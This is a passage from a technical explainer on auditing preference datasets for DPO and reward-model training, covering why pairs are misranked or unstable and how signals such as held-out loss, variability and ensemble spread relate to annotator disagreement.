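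A formula for the best model that DPO could reach shows how the starting model and the vote share combine. Suppose that training uses soft labels, with α as the share of people who prefer the chosen response, so that the loss is lowest at a margin of log(α/(1 − α)). Writing out the DPO margin and dividing by β gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

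The left side is the final log-ratio, which is positive when the best model, π*, is more likely to write the chosen response. It equals the reference model's log-ratio plus a shift that depends only on the vote share and β. In the meat example the reference model favors the rejected response by 10, so the log-ratio starts at −10. With β = 0.1, different majorities have these effects:

| Share preferring the chosen response | Margin of the best model | Shift in the log-ratio | Final log-ratio | Loss on the label |
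|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | +4.1 | −5.9 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.10 | +11.0 | +1.0 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | +22.0 | +12.0 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 4.60 | +46.0 | +36.0 | 0.01 |

A majority must exceed about 73 per cent to correct the reference model's error, so 90 per cent is enough and 60 per cent is not. The outcome depends as much on β as on the size of the majority. With β = 0.01, which some developers use, all the shifts are ten times larger, and a 60 per cent majority is enough to overcome an error of 40.

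Chen and colleagues also derive how low the loss on a single pair must go before the ranking changes. If c is the size of the reference model's error, log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x), then the tuned model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

This holds because the margin equals β times the sum of the current log-ratio and c. When the two responses are equally probable, the log-ratio is zero and the margin is βc. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. For an error of 10 with β = 0.1, the threshold is a loss of 0.31, below which the ranking flips. The 60 per cent pair in the table has improved to a loss of 0.51 but is still ranked the wrong way round, while the 75 per cent pair gets just below the threshold. For an error of 100, the threshold is 0.00005.

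Close votes could cause misranking by raw probability, but they explain little of what Chen and colleagues observed. Using Alpaca Farm's validation data, which keep four individual votes per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly trained Zephyr-7B-DPO would rank between 90 and 100 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on β. The real model ranked 42 per cent correctly. Votes too close to overcome the reference model's preference can account for at most 10 percentage points of the 58 per cent it got wrong. The rest come from training that ended far from the optimum.

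When each pair has only a majority label, DPO has no optimum at which to stop. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that this holds even for pairs where the best model under the older RLHF objective would still favor the rejected response. With unlimited training and a flexible enough model, DPO would eventually reverse every wrong ranking, so which pairs remain misranked depends partly on when the developer stopped training.

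Progress on these pairs also slows during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference log-ratio as a constant offset for each pair, and attributes the difficulty of correcting a wrong ranking to smaller gradients. However, DPO gives all pairs the same weight at the start, whatever the reference model preferred, and the weight shrinks only as the margin grows. By the time the model is about to correct a pair with an error of 10, the pair's weight is 0.27 (again with β = 0.1), and for an error of 100 it is about 0.00005. In the second case, the model has almost stopped learning from the pair, though it may still improve on it by learning from similar ones.

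Chen and colleagues print some of the pairs with the largest reference errors, and most of what is unusual about them is explained by length. In one, a user who has asked about VPN services says they will look at a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model favors the short reply by 457.6 in log-probability. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the ranking reversed. Another pair sets a long list of bath toys against a short paragraph about one toy. People might disagree about either pair because they differ in how much they want to read.

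DPO was still making progress on most pairs that stayed misranked by raw probability. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the average margin rose steadily in every group except the pairs that the model ranked correctly at first and later got wrong. An auditor who records margins would therefore leave many misranked pairs unflagged. They would still flag some, such as the VPN pair, whose average loss of 3.05 across three seeds corresponds to a probability of only about 5 per cent on its label. The models are small and old by current standards, and all of these runs used a single dataset, but the two formulas hold for a model of any size.

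### How late a model learns a pair

Margins also show when a model learns a pair. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define the learned step as the earliest training step after which the DPO margin stays above a threshold δ:

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\, t_0 : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0 \,\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4$$

Here m_t is the pair's margin at step t, calculated only for held-out pairs so that the order of the training data doesn't determine the result. A pair that crosses the threshold at step 200, drops below it at step 500 and rises back above it at step 600 has a learned step of about 600.

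Since this requires scoring every pair after every update, Gao and colleagues also use a cheaper measure, the validation loss. They split the dataset randomly in half, train a model on each half, and compute the DPO loss of each pair under the model that didn't train on it:

$$\text{VL} = -\log \sigma(\hat{m})$$

where m̂ is the margin under that model. They repeat the split three times, which takes six models and gives every pair three held-out losses, and use the average.

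An average loss above 0.69 usually, but not always, means that the models misrank the pair. For example, three models with margins of 1, 1 and −2 have an average loss of 0.92, although two of them rank the pair correctly. An auditor checking for persistent misranking should keep the three margins as well as the average.

To see whether some pairs are consistently harder than others, Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, training each of four models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on ten different samples of the data. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs. For each model, the correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93, so validation loss, which takes less computation, is a good substitute for learned step.

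This consistency is encouraging for an audit, since a signal that changed with every random seed would be useless. But disagreement between human annotators can't explain why some UltraFeedback pairs are harder to learn than others, because GPT-4 labeled the pairs.

One theoretical explanation is that the two responses in some pairs are harder to tell apart. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) analyzed how the distribution of preference data affects the speed of learning, and found that DPO tends to prioritize behaviors whose preferred and rejected responses are easier to distinguish. A model would learn a pair sooner if one response refuses and the other complies than if both comply and differ slightly in tone. Value disagreements can occur in either kind of pair. For example, two responses that take opposite sides on abortion are easy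 to tell apart, even if people disagree about which is better.

A margin of 0.4, the threshold for counting a pair as learned, means the model gives the label a probability of 0.60. If 59 per cent of people prefer a response and a model predicts exactly that, its margin is 0.36, so by this definition it never learns the pair. We should therefore expect a well-calibrated model to learn closely contested pairs late. But it would also be late to learn a pair of nearly identical responses, and some pairs in UltraFeedback are learned late even though no annotators were involved.

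### What happens when the hardest labels are reversed

Gao and colleagues found that training on the hardest pairs, those with the highest validation loss, made models worse. When they sorted the data from easy to hard, response quality first rose and then fell as training reached these pairs. Bad labels could have explained the decline, so they reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent and trained again, using Mistral 7B and a dataset of about 7,000 pairs published by Argilla. Quality still fell, and neither mixing random pairs into each batch nor changing the learning rate prevented it.

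They concluded that label errors are not the main reason these pairs are hard. The experiment supports this, but many of the labels could still be wrong. If a share p of the labels in the hardest 40 per cent are wrong, reversing every label in that group leaves a share 1 − p wrong, which reduces the number of errors only if p is more than half. The hardest 40 per cent of the 7,000 pairs is 2,800 pairs, so as many as 1,400 labels, a fifth of the dataset, could be wrong without the reversal helping.

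Evenly contested pairs would give the same result. If people divide equally on a thousand pairs like the one about meat, about 500 labels will favor the permissive answer and 500 the strict one, depending on who sat on each panel. Reversing all the labels still leaves about 500 on each side, so the model has no clearer pattern to learn. The reversal could therefore have failed because the dataset is full of even splits, or because the two responses are usually about equally good.

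In an uneven split where most people favor the permissive answer, the model will mostly misrank pairs where the strict answer won. Reversing only those pairs would make the labels more uniform and easier to fit. The data would look cleaner because the reversal had removed a minority view.

Gao and colleagues' measure of quality also limits what the experiment can show about values. They used a reward model, ArmoRM, to compare the trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 general prompts. This score might barely have changed even if reversing the labels had changed what the model writes about abortion or immigration.

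Gao and colleagues also tried a more selective reversal, using the reward model ArmoRM to decide label by label which ones in UltraFeedback to reverse. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 15.4 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 19.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Training only on the easier half of the data raised it to 27.1 and 24.9 per cent, respectively. If ArmoRM found most of the wrong labels, few of them can have mattered. But it may have missed many, because a reward model can make the same mistakes as the judge that labeled the data.

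*PLC-DPO* (2026) separates reversed labels from ambiguous pairs. It trains in the opposite direction on pairs whose labels are probably backward, and for ambiguous pairs it uses a loss that discourages a large margin either way. When the researchers removed these components one at a time, removing the reversal hurt performance more than removing the loss for ambiguous pairs. So reversing labels can help when the method selects those that are probably wrong, whereas a blanket reversal of the hardest 40 per cent includes no such selection.

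Gao and colleagues' examples complicate their conclusion. They print the three pairs with the highest validation loss in the Argilla dataset and describe two as mislabeled. One prompt asks the model to add punctuation to a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does so, while the chosen one adds a long description of the coast. Another prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets and allows three answers. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is an excited paragraph beginning "Oh my gosh!" Among the easiest pairs, the responses with giggling and baby talk are the rejected ones. A model that has learned to rank such responses low will misrank a pair whose label favors one. Errors may therefore be common among the pairs with the highest loss, even if they are a minority of the hardest 40 per cent.

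### When a larger model gets it right

Gao and colleagues favor capacity as the explanation, meaning that some pairs require skills the model lacks. Their sample pairs from around the 60th percentile of validation loss, where performance began to decline, are correctly labelled but difficult. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. A model that can't do the addition can't verify that the chosen answer is right, so it has to rely on superficial features.

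If capacity is the problem, larger models should be able to use more of the data. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, training each one ten times on the Argilla pairs in order of difficulty. They then fitted a curve to the quality of the responses and took its peak as the best amount of data to use:

| Model size | Share of the data at the peak, easiest pairs first |
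|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

The pairs that were hard for larger models were usually hard for smaller ones too. If every pair that was hard for the 14-billion-parameter model was also hard for the 3-billion one, the larger model could correctly rank about half of the pairs that the smaller one still got wrong at its peak. An outsider who audited with a small model to save money would therefore flag many pairs because of the model's limits, not because of anything about the people who labeled them.

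The peaks are indirect evidence, however, because they show how much data improves the responses, not how many pairs each model ranks correctly. Bad labels might also do less harm to a larger model, which would move its peak in the same direction. And hard pairs aren't always harmful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from training on the 10 to 15 per cent of pairs with the smallest differences in DPO reward, although a small difference isn't the same as a high held-out loss.

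Capacity explains even less when there is no objectively right answer. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then measured the loss on 12 other test sets. The loss fell steadily on tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers as the models and training data grew. Larger models improved on more of the tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge than smaller ones did. There was no such trend on tests of subjective preferences, which included the HelpSteer2 data.

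Wang and colleagues point to style as the explanation. Their larger models were more neutral about style, while some of the subjective tests favored longer or richer responses. The models had also learned from StackExchange votes, not from the subjective datasets, so the result shows that one kind of preference doesn't carry over well to another. It is not good evidence that subjective pairs involve values that no amount of capacity can reconcile. A large model trained directly on HelpSteer2 might still rank many of those pairs correctly.

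An auditor can use model size as a filter. If a 3-billion-parameter model misranks a held-out pair and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the same data ranks it correctly, the smaller model most likely lacked some knowledge or skill. If both misrank it, the cause could still be a wrong label, the style of the responses or the annotators' values.

### Causes that have nothing to do with values

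A model can misrank some pairs even when the preferences are consistent, if some comparisons are much more common than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this with three responses whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response the highest probability, 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five for each of the other two pairs, the best response's probability falls to 0.21, the lowest of the three. The true scores were the same in both cases, so differing values did not cause the misranking.

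With billions of parameters, a language model has far more freedom than this toy model. But it still uses the same parameters for every pair, so common kinds of pairs can determine how it ranks a rare one. It can therefore misrank a pair about an unusual subject for the same reason it can misrank one that reflects an unusual opinion.

| Cause of misranking | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The chosen response is long, so its raw probability is low | Whether the margin is also negative |
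| The reference model strongly favors the rejected response | Whether the margin is also negative |
| Training ended before the model learned the pair | Whether the margin was still rising at the last checkpoints |
| The model lacks a skill, such as arithmetic or Filipino | Whether a larger model ranks the pair correctly |
| The label is backward | Whether the chosen response fails to do what the prompt asks |
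| Other kinds of pairs greatly outnumber this one | Whether the ranking changes with more pairs like it |

Contested values can also lead to misranking, but they seldom produce the highest losses. If people divide evenly on a pair and the model predicts this, its margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 whichever response the label favors. For the thousand meat pairs where 60 per cent of people favor the permissive answer, the model's best margin was about 0.8, so the loss is 1.17 on a pair where the strict answer won. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair where the model confidently favors the better response, with a margin of 3, the loss is 3.05. A list sorted by held-out loss will therefore tend to start with mistakes and oddities, as Gao and colleagues' examples did, and an auditor looking for contested values would have to read well past them.

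## Pairs on which a model wavers

A model learns some pairs, persistently misranks others, and changes its ranking of the rest from one checkpoint to the next. An auditor can't assume from this wavering that annotators were divided too. Papers on preference data use "variance" for several quantities, and a pair can score high on one and low on another.

### Five kinds of variance

In the example about eating meat, three of five annotators preferred response A. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of the votes is α(1 − α) = 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25 for an even split. Where annotators give scores instead of votes, as in HelpSteer2, the equivalent is the variance of their scores. An auditor wants to know this variance but usually lacks the votes to calculate it. The other four quantities come from models:

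| Quantity | What changes between measurements | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across annotators | The person judging | The pair |
| Variability over epochs | The checkpoint | The pair and the training run |
| Forgetting events | The checkpoint, counting only changes from a right ranking to a wrong one | The pair and the training run |
| Disagreement between retrained reward models | The random seed, the order of the data or the sample of data | The pair |
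| Variance over sampled responses | The responses | The prompt |

The last of these isn't a property of a single pair. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) call their version preference variance (PVar) and use it to choose prompts for DPO.

### From forgetting events to data maps

The measures based on a training record come from work on ordinary classification. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which a network that has classified an example correctly gets it wrong the next time. Checking every example after every update would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a training batch, which makes their counts lower bounds.

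In all five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the networks learned 31 per cent of the images and never forgot them. The number of times a network forgot each image correlated at 0.89 between runs with different random seeds, so chance explains little of the variation between images. When the researchers gave a fifth of the images random labels, the network forgot those images most often, and it either never learned each one or forgot it at least once.

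For a preference pair, a forgetting event is a change from a positive margin to a negative one. When Toneva and colleagues sort examples by forgetting events, they treat those the network never learns as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. An auditor who borrows the method to find wavering pairs should watch for this, because it would put persistently misranked pairs at the top of the list.

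Two methods from 2020 replaced the count with averages. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, averaged the margin over epochs. In classification, the margin is the score of the recorded class minus the highest score of any other class. With only two possible outcomes it becomes the ordinary margin of a preference pair:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} m_e$$

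Here E is the number of epochs and m_e the margin at epoch e. If someone has labeled a photograph of a bird as a dog, training on that photograph pushes the network towards "dog", while training on other photographs of birds pushes it towards "bird". The average margin shows which push was stronger. Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the learning rate first drops, because the network would otherwise memorize the wrong labels.

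To decide how low an average must be to be suspicious, the researchers assign some images to a class that doesn't exist and use the averages of those images as a threshold. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so an auditor would have to reverse some labels on purpose instead, and a few of those reversals would correct labels that were already wrong. Zero is not a safe threshold, because on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, up to 40 per cent of correctly labeled images had a negative average when the researchers had corrupted 40 per cent of the labels.

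Dataset cartography, the method of Swayamdipta and colleagues, keeps a measure of spread as well. With p_e for the probability on the recorded label at epoch e, confidence and variability are

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat{s} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e - \hat{\mu}\right)^2}$$

Plotting variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical one gives a map of the dataset. Three invented pairs, followed over five epochs, show how the measures compare:

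| Probability on the label, by epoch | Confidence | Variability | Average margin | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −1.11 | Never learned |

The top pair belongs to the region that Swayamdipta and colleagues call easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. The bottom pair is hard to learn, and an auditor would call it persistently misranked. The middle pair, with high variability, is "ambiguous", a word that here describes the model's behavior and not the text or the annotators. (For the forgetting count, a probability of exactly 0.50 counts as a wrong ranking.)

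Variability does not depend on the order of the values. If the middle pair's probabilities had been 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, its confidence and variability would have been the same, but the model would have learned it steadily without ever forgetting it. High variability can therefore mean that the model went back and forth or that the probability started low and finished high. An auditor interested in wavering should keep the whole series, or at least record forgetting events alongside variability.

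The two measures overlap only partly. In *SOI Matters*, Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on classification tasks for ten epochs and marked the examples that a model forgot and later relearned. On a map of Persian sentences, these examples appeared in all three regions, but most often in the ambiguous one.

High variability isn't evidence of bad data either. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable third of WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, and it scored 87.6 per cent on a separate test, compared with 86.0 per cent for a model trained on the full dataset. A developer who deletes such examples as noise might lose some of the most useful ones.

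### Why an evenly contested pair can hold still

The training loss does not favor wavering on pairs that divide annotators. If annotators split evenly on a pair and the data contain both labels in equal numbers, the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the vote, which is zero here. The same is true with a soft label. Moving the margin one point away from zero in either direction raises the loss by 0.12, so a model that minimizes the loss keeps the margin at zero and gives each response a probability of 0.50 at every checkpoint.

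On the map, this pair would have a confidence of 0.50 and a variability close to zero. That puts it halfway up the left edge, between the easy and hard regions and opposite the ambiguous one. Its forgetting count could still be high. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 contain two forgetting events, as many as the wavering pair in the table, but their variability is only 0.01.

Real training is noisy, because the model sees one label at a time. A simplified model shows how much that matters. Suppose, as before, that a large group of pairs like the one about meat share a single margin m, and that each training step changes it by

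$$\Delta m = \eta\,\big(y - \sigma(m)\big)$$

where y is 1 if the label favors the permissive answer and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the step. If a share α of the labels favor the permissive answer, the random variation in y has a variance of α(1 − α). The force that pulls the margin back to the log-odds is also proportional to α(1 − α). The two cancel, and for small steps the margin ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of about

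$$\sqrt{\eta/2}$$

which doesn't depend on α. With η = 0.02, the margin fluctuates by about 0.1 whether the labels split 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. In probabilities, the fluctuation is about 0.025 for the even split and 0.009 for the lopsided one. The even split does move more on this scale, but both figures are far below the 0.19 of the wavering pair, and a change in the learning rate could easily hide the difference.

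A dataset usually keeps only one label per pair. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues treat that label as a single sample from the votes annotators would cast. They calculate that when between 30 and 70 per cent of annotators would prefer a given response, estimating that share to within ten percentage points would take between 28 and 97 labels per pair, depending on the certainty required.

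With one label per pair, the model can still learn the even split from similar pairs with opposite labels, as in the calculation above. But a large model can also memorize each label separately. Its probabilities on an evenly contested pair might then be 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99, which gives a variability of 0.19. The pair would look as "ambiguous" as the wavering one, although the model never changed its ranking after the first epoch. Any pair the model had to memorize would show the same rise, including a mislabeled one.

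An evenly contested pair can have low variability because the model has settled at zero, or high variability because the model is memorizing an arbitrary label. Swayamdipta and colleagues interpret variability as the model's uncertainty, and find that it adds little information about human agreement once confidence is known.

### Too few epochs to waver in

Wavering takes several epochs to detect, but preference training often lasts only one to three. Guo and colleagues trained with DPO for two epochs, while Swayamdipta and colleagues used five or six for their maps. If an auditor records one probability per epoch, variability after two epochs is half the difference between the two values, so it is 0.20 whether the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.80 or falls from 0.80 to 0.40. With three epochs, each pair can have at most one forgetting event.

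Saving checkpoints within an epoch gives more measurements of each pair, but Swayamdipta and colleagues advise ignoring the first few steps, until training has stabilized. This matters especially for DPO, because every pair starts at a probability of 0.50, and a pair that the model learns quickly would otherwise get a high variability from the initial jump. A pair's probability also jumps when the model trains on that pair, so changes are easier to interpret in held-out pairs.

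In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) normally trained their reward models for one or two epochs, but for a cartography of preference data they trained for five and discarded the first as too noisy. They used margins instead of probabilities. They mapped three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to questions; Stack, where the labels come from votes on technical answers; and RLCD, where a program deliberately wrote one response to be better and the other to be worse.

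Most pairs had margins close to zero that hardly changed during the four recorded epochs, so the models had neither learned these pairs nor wavered on them. An evenly contested pair whose margin had settled would look like this, but so would a pair of equally good responses or one whose difference the model couldn't detect. The reward model for WebGPT ranked only 61.5 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, which suggests that undetected differences were common.

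Where margins varied on Stack and RLCD, they tended to be positive, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that the models were learning correct distinctions on those pairs. The spread is therefore ambiguous, as in the reordered example, because it came at least partly from the models' progress in training. It appeared even in RLCD, which had no annotators to disagree. The WebGPT map was more symmetrical around zero. In all three datasets, the strongest predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed response length.

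### Asking several reward models

An auditor can also train the reward model several times and compare the results, which works even if each run lasts a single epoch. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, five models share the same data and settings but use different random seeds, which change the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the part that produces the score. Training five models takes five times the computation of training one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes versions that need less computation because the models share most of their parameters, though models that share more parameters are likely to share more errors.

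The spread between such models depends on how many similar pairs the data contain much more than on how annotators vote. If each model estimated a vote share from its own random sample of n similar pairs, the standard deviation of the estimates would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

For an even split, the spread is 0.16 with ten similar pairs and 0.016 with a thousand. For a 90 per cent majority, it is 0.09 and 0.009. Reducing the number of similar pairs a hundredfold multiplies the spread by ten, while going from a 90 per cent majority to an even split less than doubles it. A rare subject on which nearly everyone agrees can therefore produce a larger spread between models than a common one on which people split evenly.

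In practice, the models' predictions tend to be close together. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an ensemble of five small reward models, each trained for one epoch on a different 90 per cent of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The ensemble was only 66 per cent accurate on test pairs, but the standard deviation of the models' probabilities averaged just 0.039. The models shared most of their training pairs, so they probably made many of the same errors.

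The most detailed study of this kind is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders. For each training pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. About 25 per cent of pairs had a negative mean, even though all ten models had trained on them. The standard deviation was low for pairs with a mean near zero and rose towards both extremes, so the models' margins differed most on pairs that they ranked very clearly, rightly or wrongly.

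This is the opposite of what someone looking for divided annotators might expect, but much of it may be due to the scale. The paper gives three examples, and an approximate conversion of their margins into probabilities reverses the pattern:

| Prompt | Mean margin | Spread of the margins | Approximate spread of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | Below 0.01 |
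| Help with an outdoor running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | Below 0.01 |

Margins of 8 and 10 both mean near certainty, and their losses barely differ, so training doesn't make the ten models agree on the exact number. Near zero, a small change in the margin changes the probability noticeably. An auditor who sorts pairs by the spread in margins will get a very different list from one who sorts by the spread in probabilities.

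The running pair also shows that we can infer little about values from a mean near zero. Both responses only ask the user what they are looking for, in slightly different words. Wang and colleagues call the pair ambiguous, and people probably wouldn't care much which response they got.

They also had GPT-4 label validation pairs. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4 per cent of a group with means near zero, and 16.4 per cent of the 500 with the lowest. The lowest group seems to contain many reversed labels. In line with this, reversing the labels of the lowest 20 per cent of training pairs improved accuracy on the validation set, whereas Gao and colleagues had gained nothing by reversing the hardest 40 per cent of theirs. Reversal helps only when most of the labels are wrong, which is more likely in a smaller group from the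 very bottom.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4 label each of 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times. They sorted the pairs by the size of a reward model's margin, ignoring its sign. In the fifth with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40 per cent of pairs, and it agreed with the original labels less than 50 per cent of the time. In the fifth with the largest margins, it gave the same answer every time on more than half of the pairs and agreed with the original labels 83 per cent of the time.

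Both experiments connect inconsistent labels with a small margin, which can occur without any disagreement between models. But GPT-4 is a single AI judge, so its repeated answers measure how unsure it is between two responses, not disagreement among people with different values.

### Variance between responses

PVar is calculated for a whole prompt rather than for an individual pair. Guo and colleagues sample five responses to the prompt from a language model, score them with a reward model, and convert the difference between any two scores into a probability p that one response beats the other. PVar is the variance of p over all pairs of responses, counting each pair in both directions. The average p is always 0.5, because if A beats B with a probability of 0.8, B beats A with a probability of 0.2. PVar is therefore the average of (p − 0.5)² over the pairs.

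An evenly matched pair contributes nothing, and a pair with a certain winner contributes 0.25, the maximum. If the reward model's probabilities match the vote shares, so that p = α, PVar is the mirror image of the variance across annotators:

$$\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The meat pair has a variance of 0.24 across annotators and contributes 0.01 to PVar. An auditor who picked prompts with high PVar to find contested values would get the prompts on which a well-calibrated reward model predicts the most agreement. Guo and colleagues give the example "How to hack a computer?", which some responses refuse to answer and others answer. People may well disagree about some refusals, but PVar is high here because the reward model scores one kind of response clearly above the other.

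PVar is useful for its intended purpose of efficient training. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its PVar, so the model learns little from prompts with low PVar. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, it won 37.0 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with a peak of 36.5 per cent when they trained it on the full dataset.

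A second method, the Alignment Data Map, doesn't require training a model on the pairs first, though its name suggests a training record. In *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer each prompt in UltraFeedback. They then used another model to measure, from 0 to 1, how similar in meaning each existing response was to GPT-4o's answer. The map plots the mean and spread of these similarities for each prompt. The method doesn't use GPT-4o to grade the responses.

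Here a high spread means that some responses resemble GPT-4o's answer much more than others do. One prompt is a quiz question with the answer "LaVern Baker", and its four responses have similarities of 0.22, 1.00, 0.08 and 0.11. Their standard deviation is 0.38, far above the cutoff of 0.018 for the high-variance third of the data, because one response is right and the others are wrong. On the meat question, a response could score low because it takes a different side from GPT-4o, and the map can't distinguish such a response from an incorrect one.

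High variance also had the opposite effect on training. Lee and colleagues' models had lower average win rates when trained on the high-variance third than on a random third, at 28.1 against 32.6 per cent for Mistral 7B and 33.7 against 38.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The best third had a high mean similarity and a low spread. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, because the two studies measured different kinds of variance, but advice to keep or discard "high-variance data" is of little use unless it specifies which kind.

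### A spread for the whole dataset

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from the idea that people differ in how strongly they prefer one response to another. Ordinary DPO multiplies the difference between the two gains by a fixed number, β. MixDPO treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution along with the language model:

$$L_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big]$$

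The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the possible values of β. If one value fits the whole dataset, the distribution can narrow to that value, and the method becomes ordinary DPO. If some choices look decisive and others nearly random, a wider distribution may fit better.

Imai and colleagues trained two small models, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, on three datasets. The learned variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment, which are more value-laden. They interpret the variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset.

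The datasets fall in the order one would expect if contested values widened the distribution. But β is always positive, so it can't represent people who want opposite things. The response with the larger gain keeps a probability above 0.5, however wide the distribution is. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. PRISM's responses often differ little on values, so near-ties could also explain a wide range of strengths in that dataset.

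The distribution also describes the dataset as a whole. An auditor could use its variance to decide which of several datasets to examine first, but not to choose which pairs to read.

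## Whether these signals find annotator disagreement

The most direct test of an audit compares its signals with the votes of individual annotators. In classification tasks, where annotators sort single texts or images into categories, a model's confidence follows their disagreement moderately well and sometimes very well. For preference pairs, researchers have mostly tested the margin of a finished reward model, which did no better than guessing at finding disagreement.

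### Offensive posts, where confidence follows agreement

The most favorable evidence from a training record comes from work on detecting offensive language. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, for five epochs on three collections of social media posts, using one aggregated label per post. They recorded confidence, the average probability that the model gave to that label, and compared it with agreement, the share of a post's annotators who had voted with the majority.

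| Dataset | Posts | Labels per post, on average | Correlation of confidence with agreement | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 10,440 | 5 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45,318 | 3.2 | 0.37 | 14% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 20% |

The two quantities share between 14 and 20 per cent of their variance, which is the square of their correlation. The correlations can also be converted to AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random contested post above a random uncontested one, and guessing gives 0.5. If both quantities were normally distributed and an auditor labelled the half of the posts with the least agreement as contested, the three correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.67 to 0.71.

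The true relationship may be stronger than the measured correlation suggests. With two or three labels per post, many posts that would divide a larger panel are unanimous by chance, which lowers the correlation. The model was trained only on the aggregated labels, so its signal of disagreement must have come from the posts and from how their labels fit with the rest of the data.

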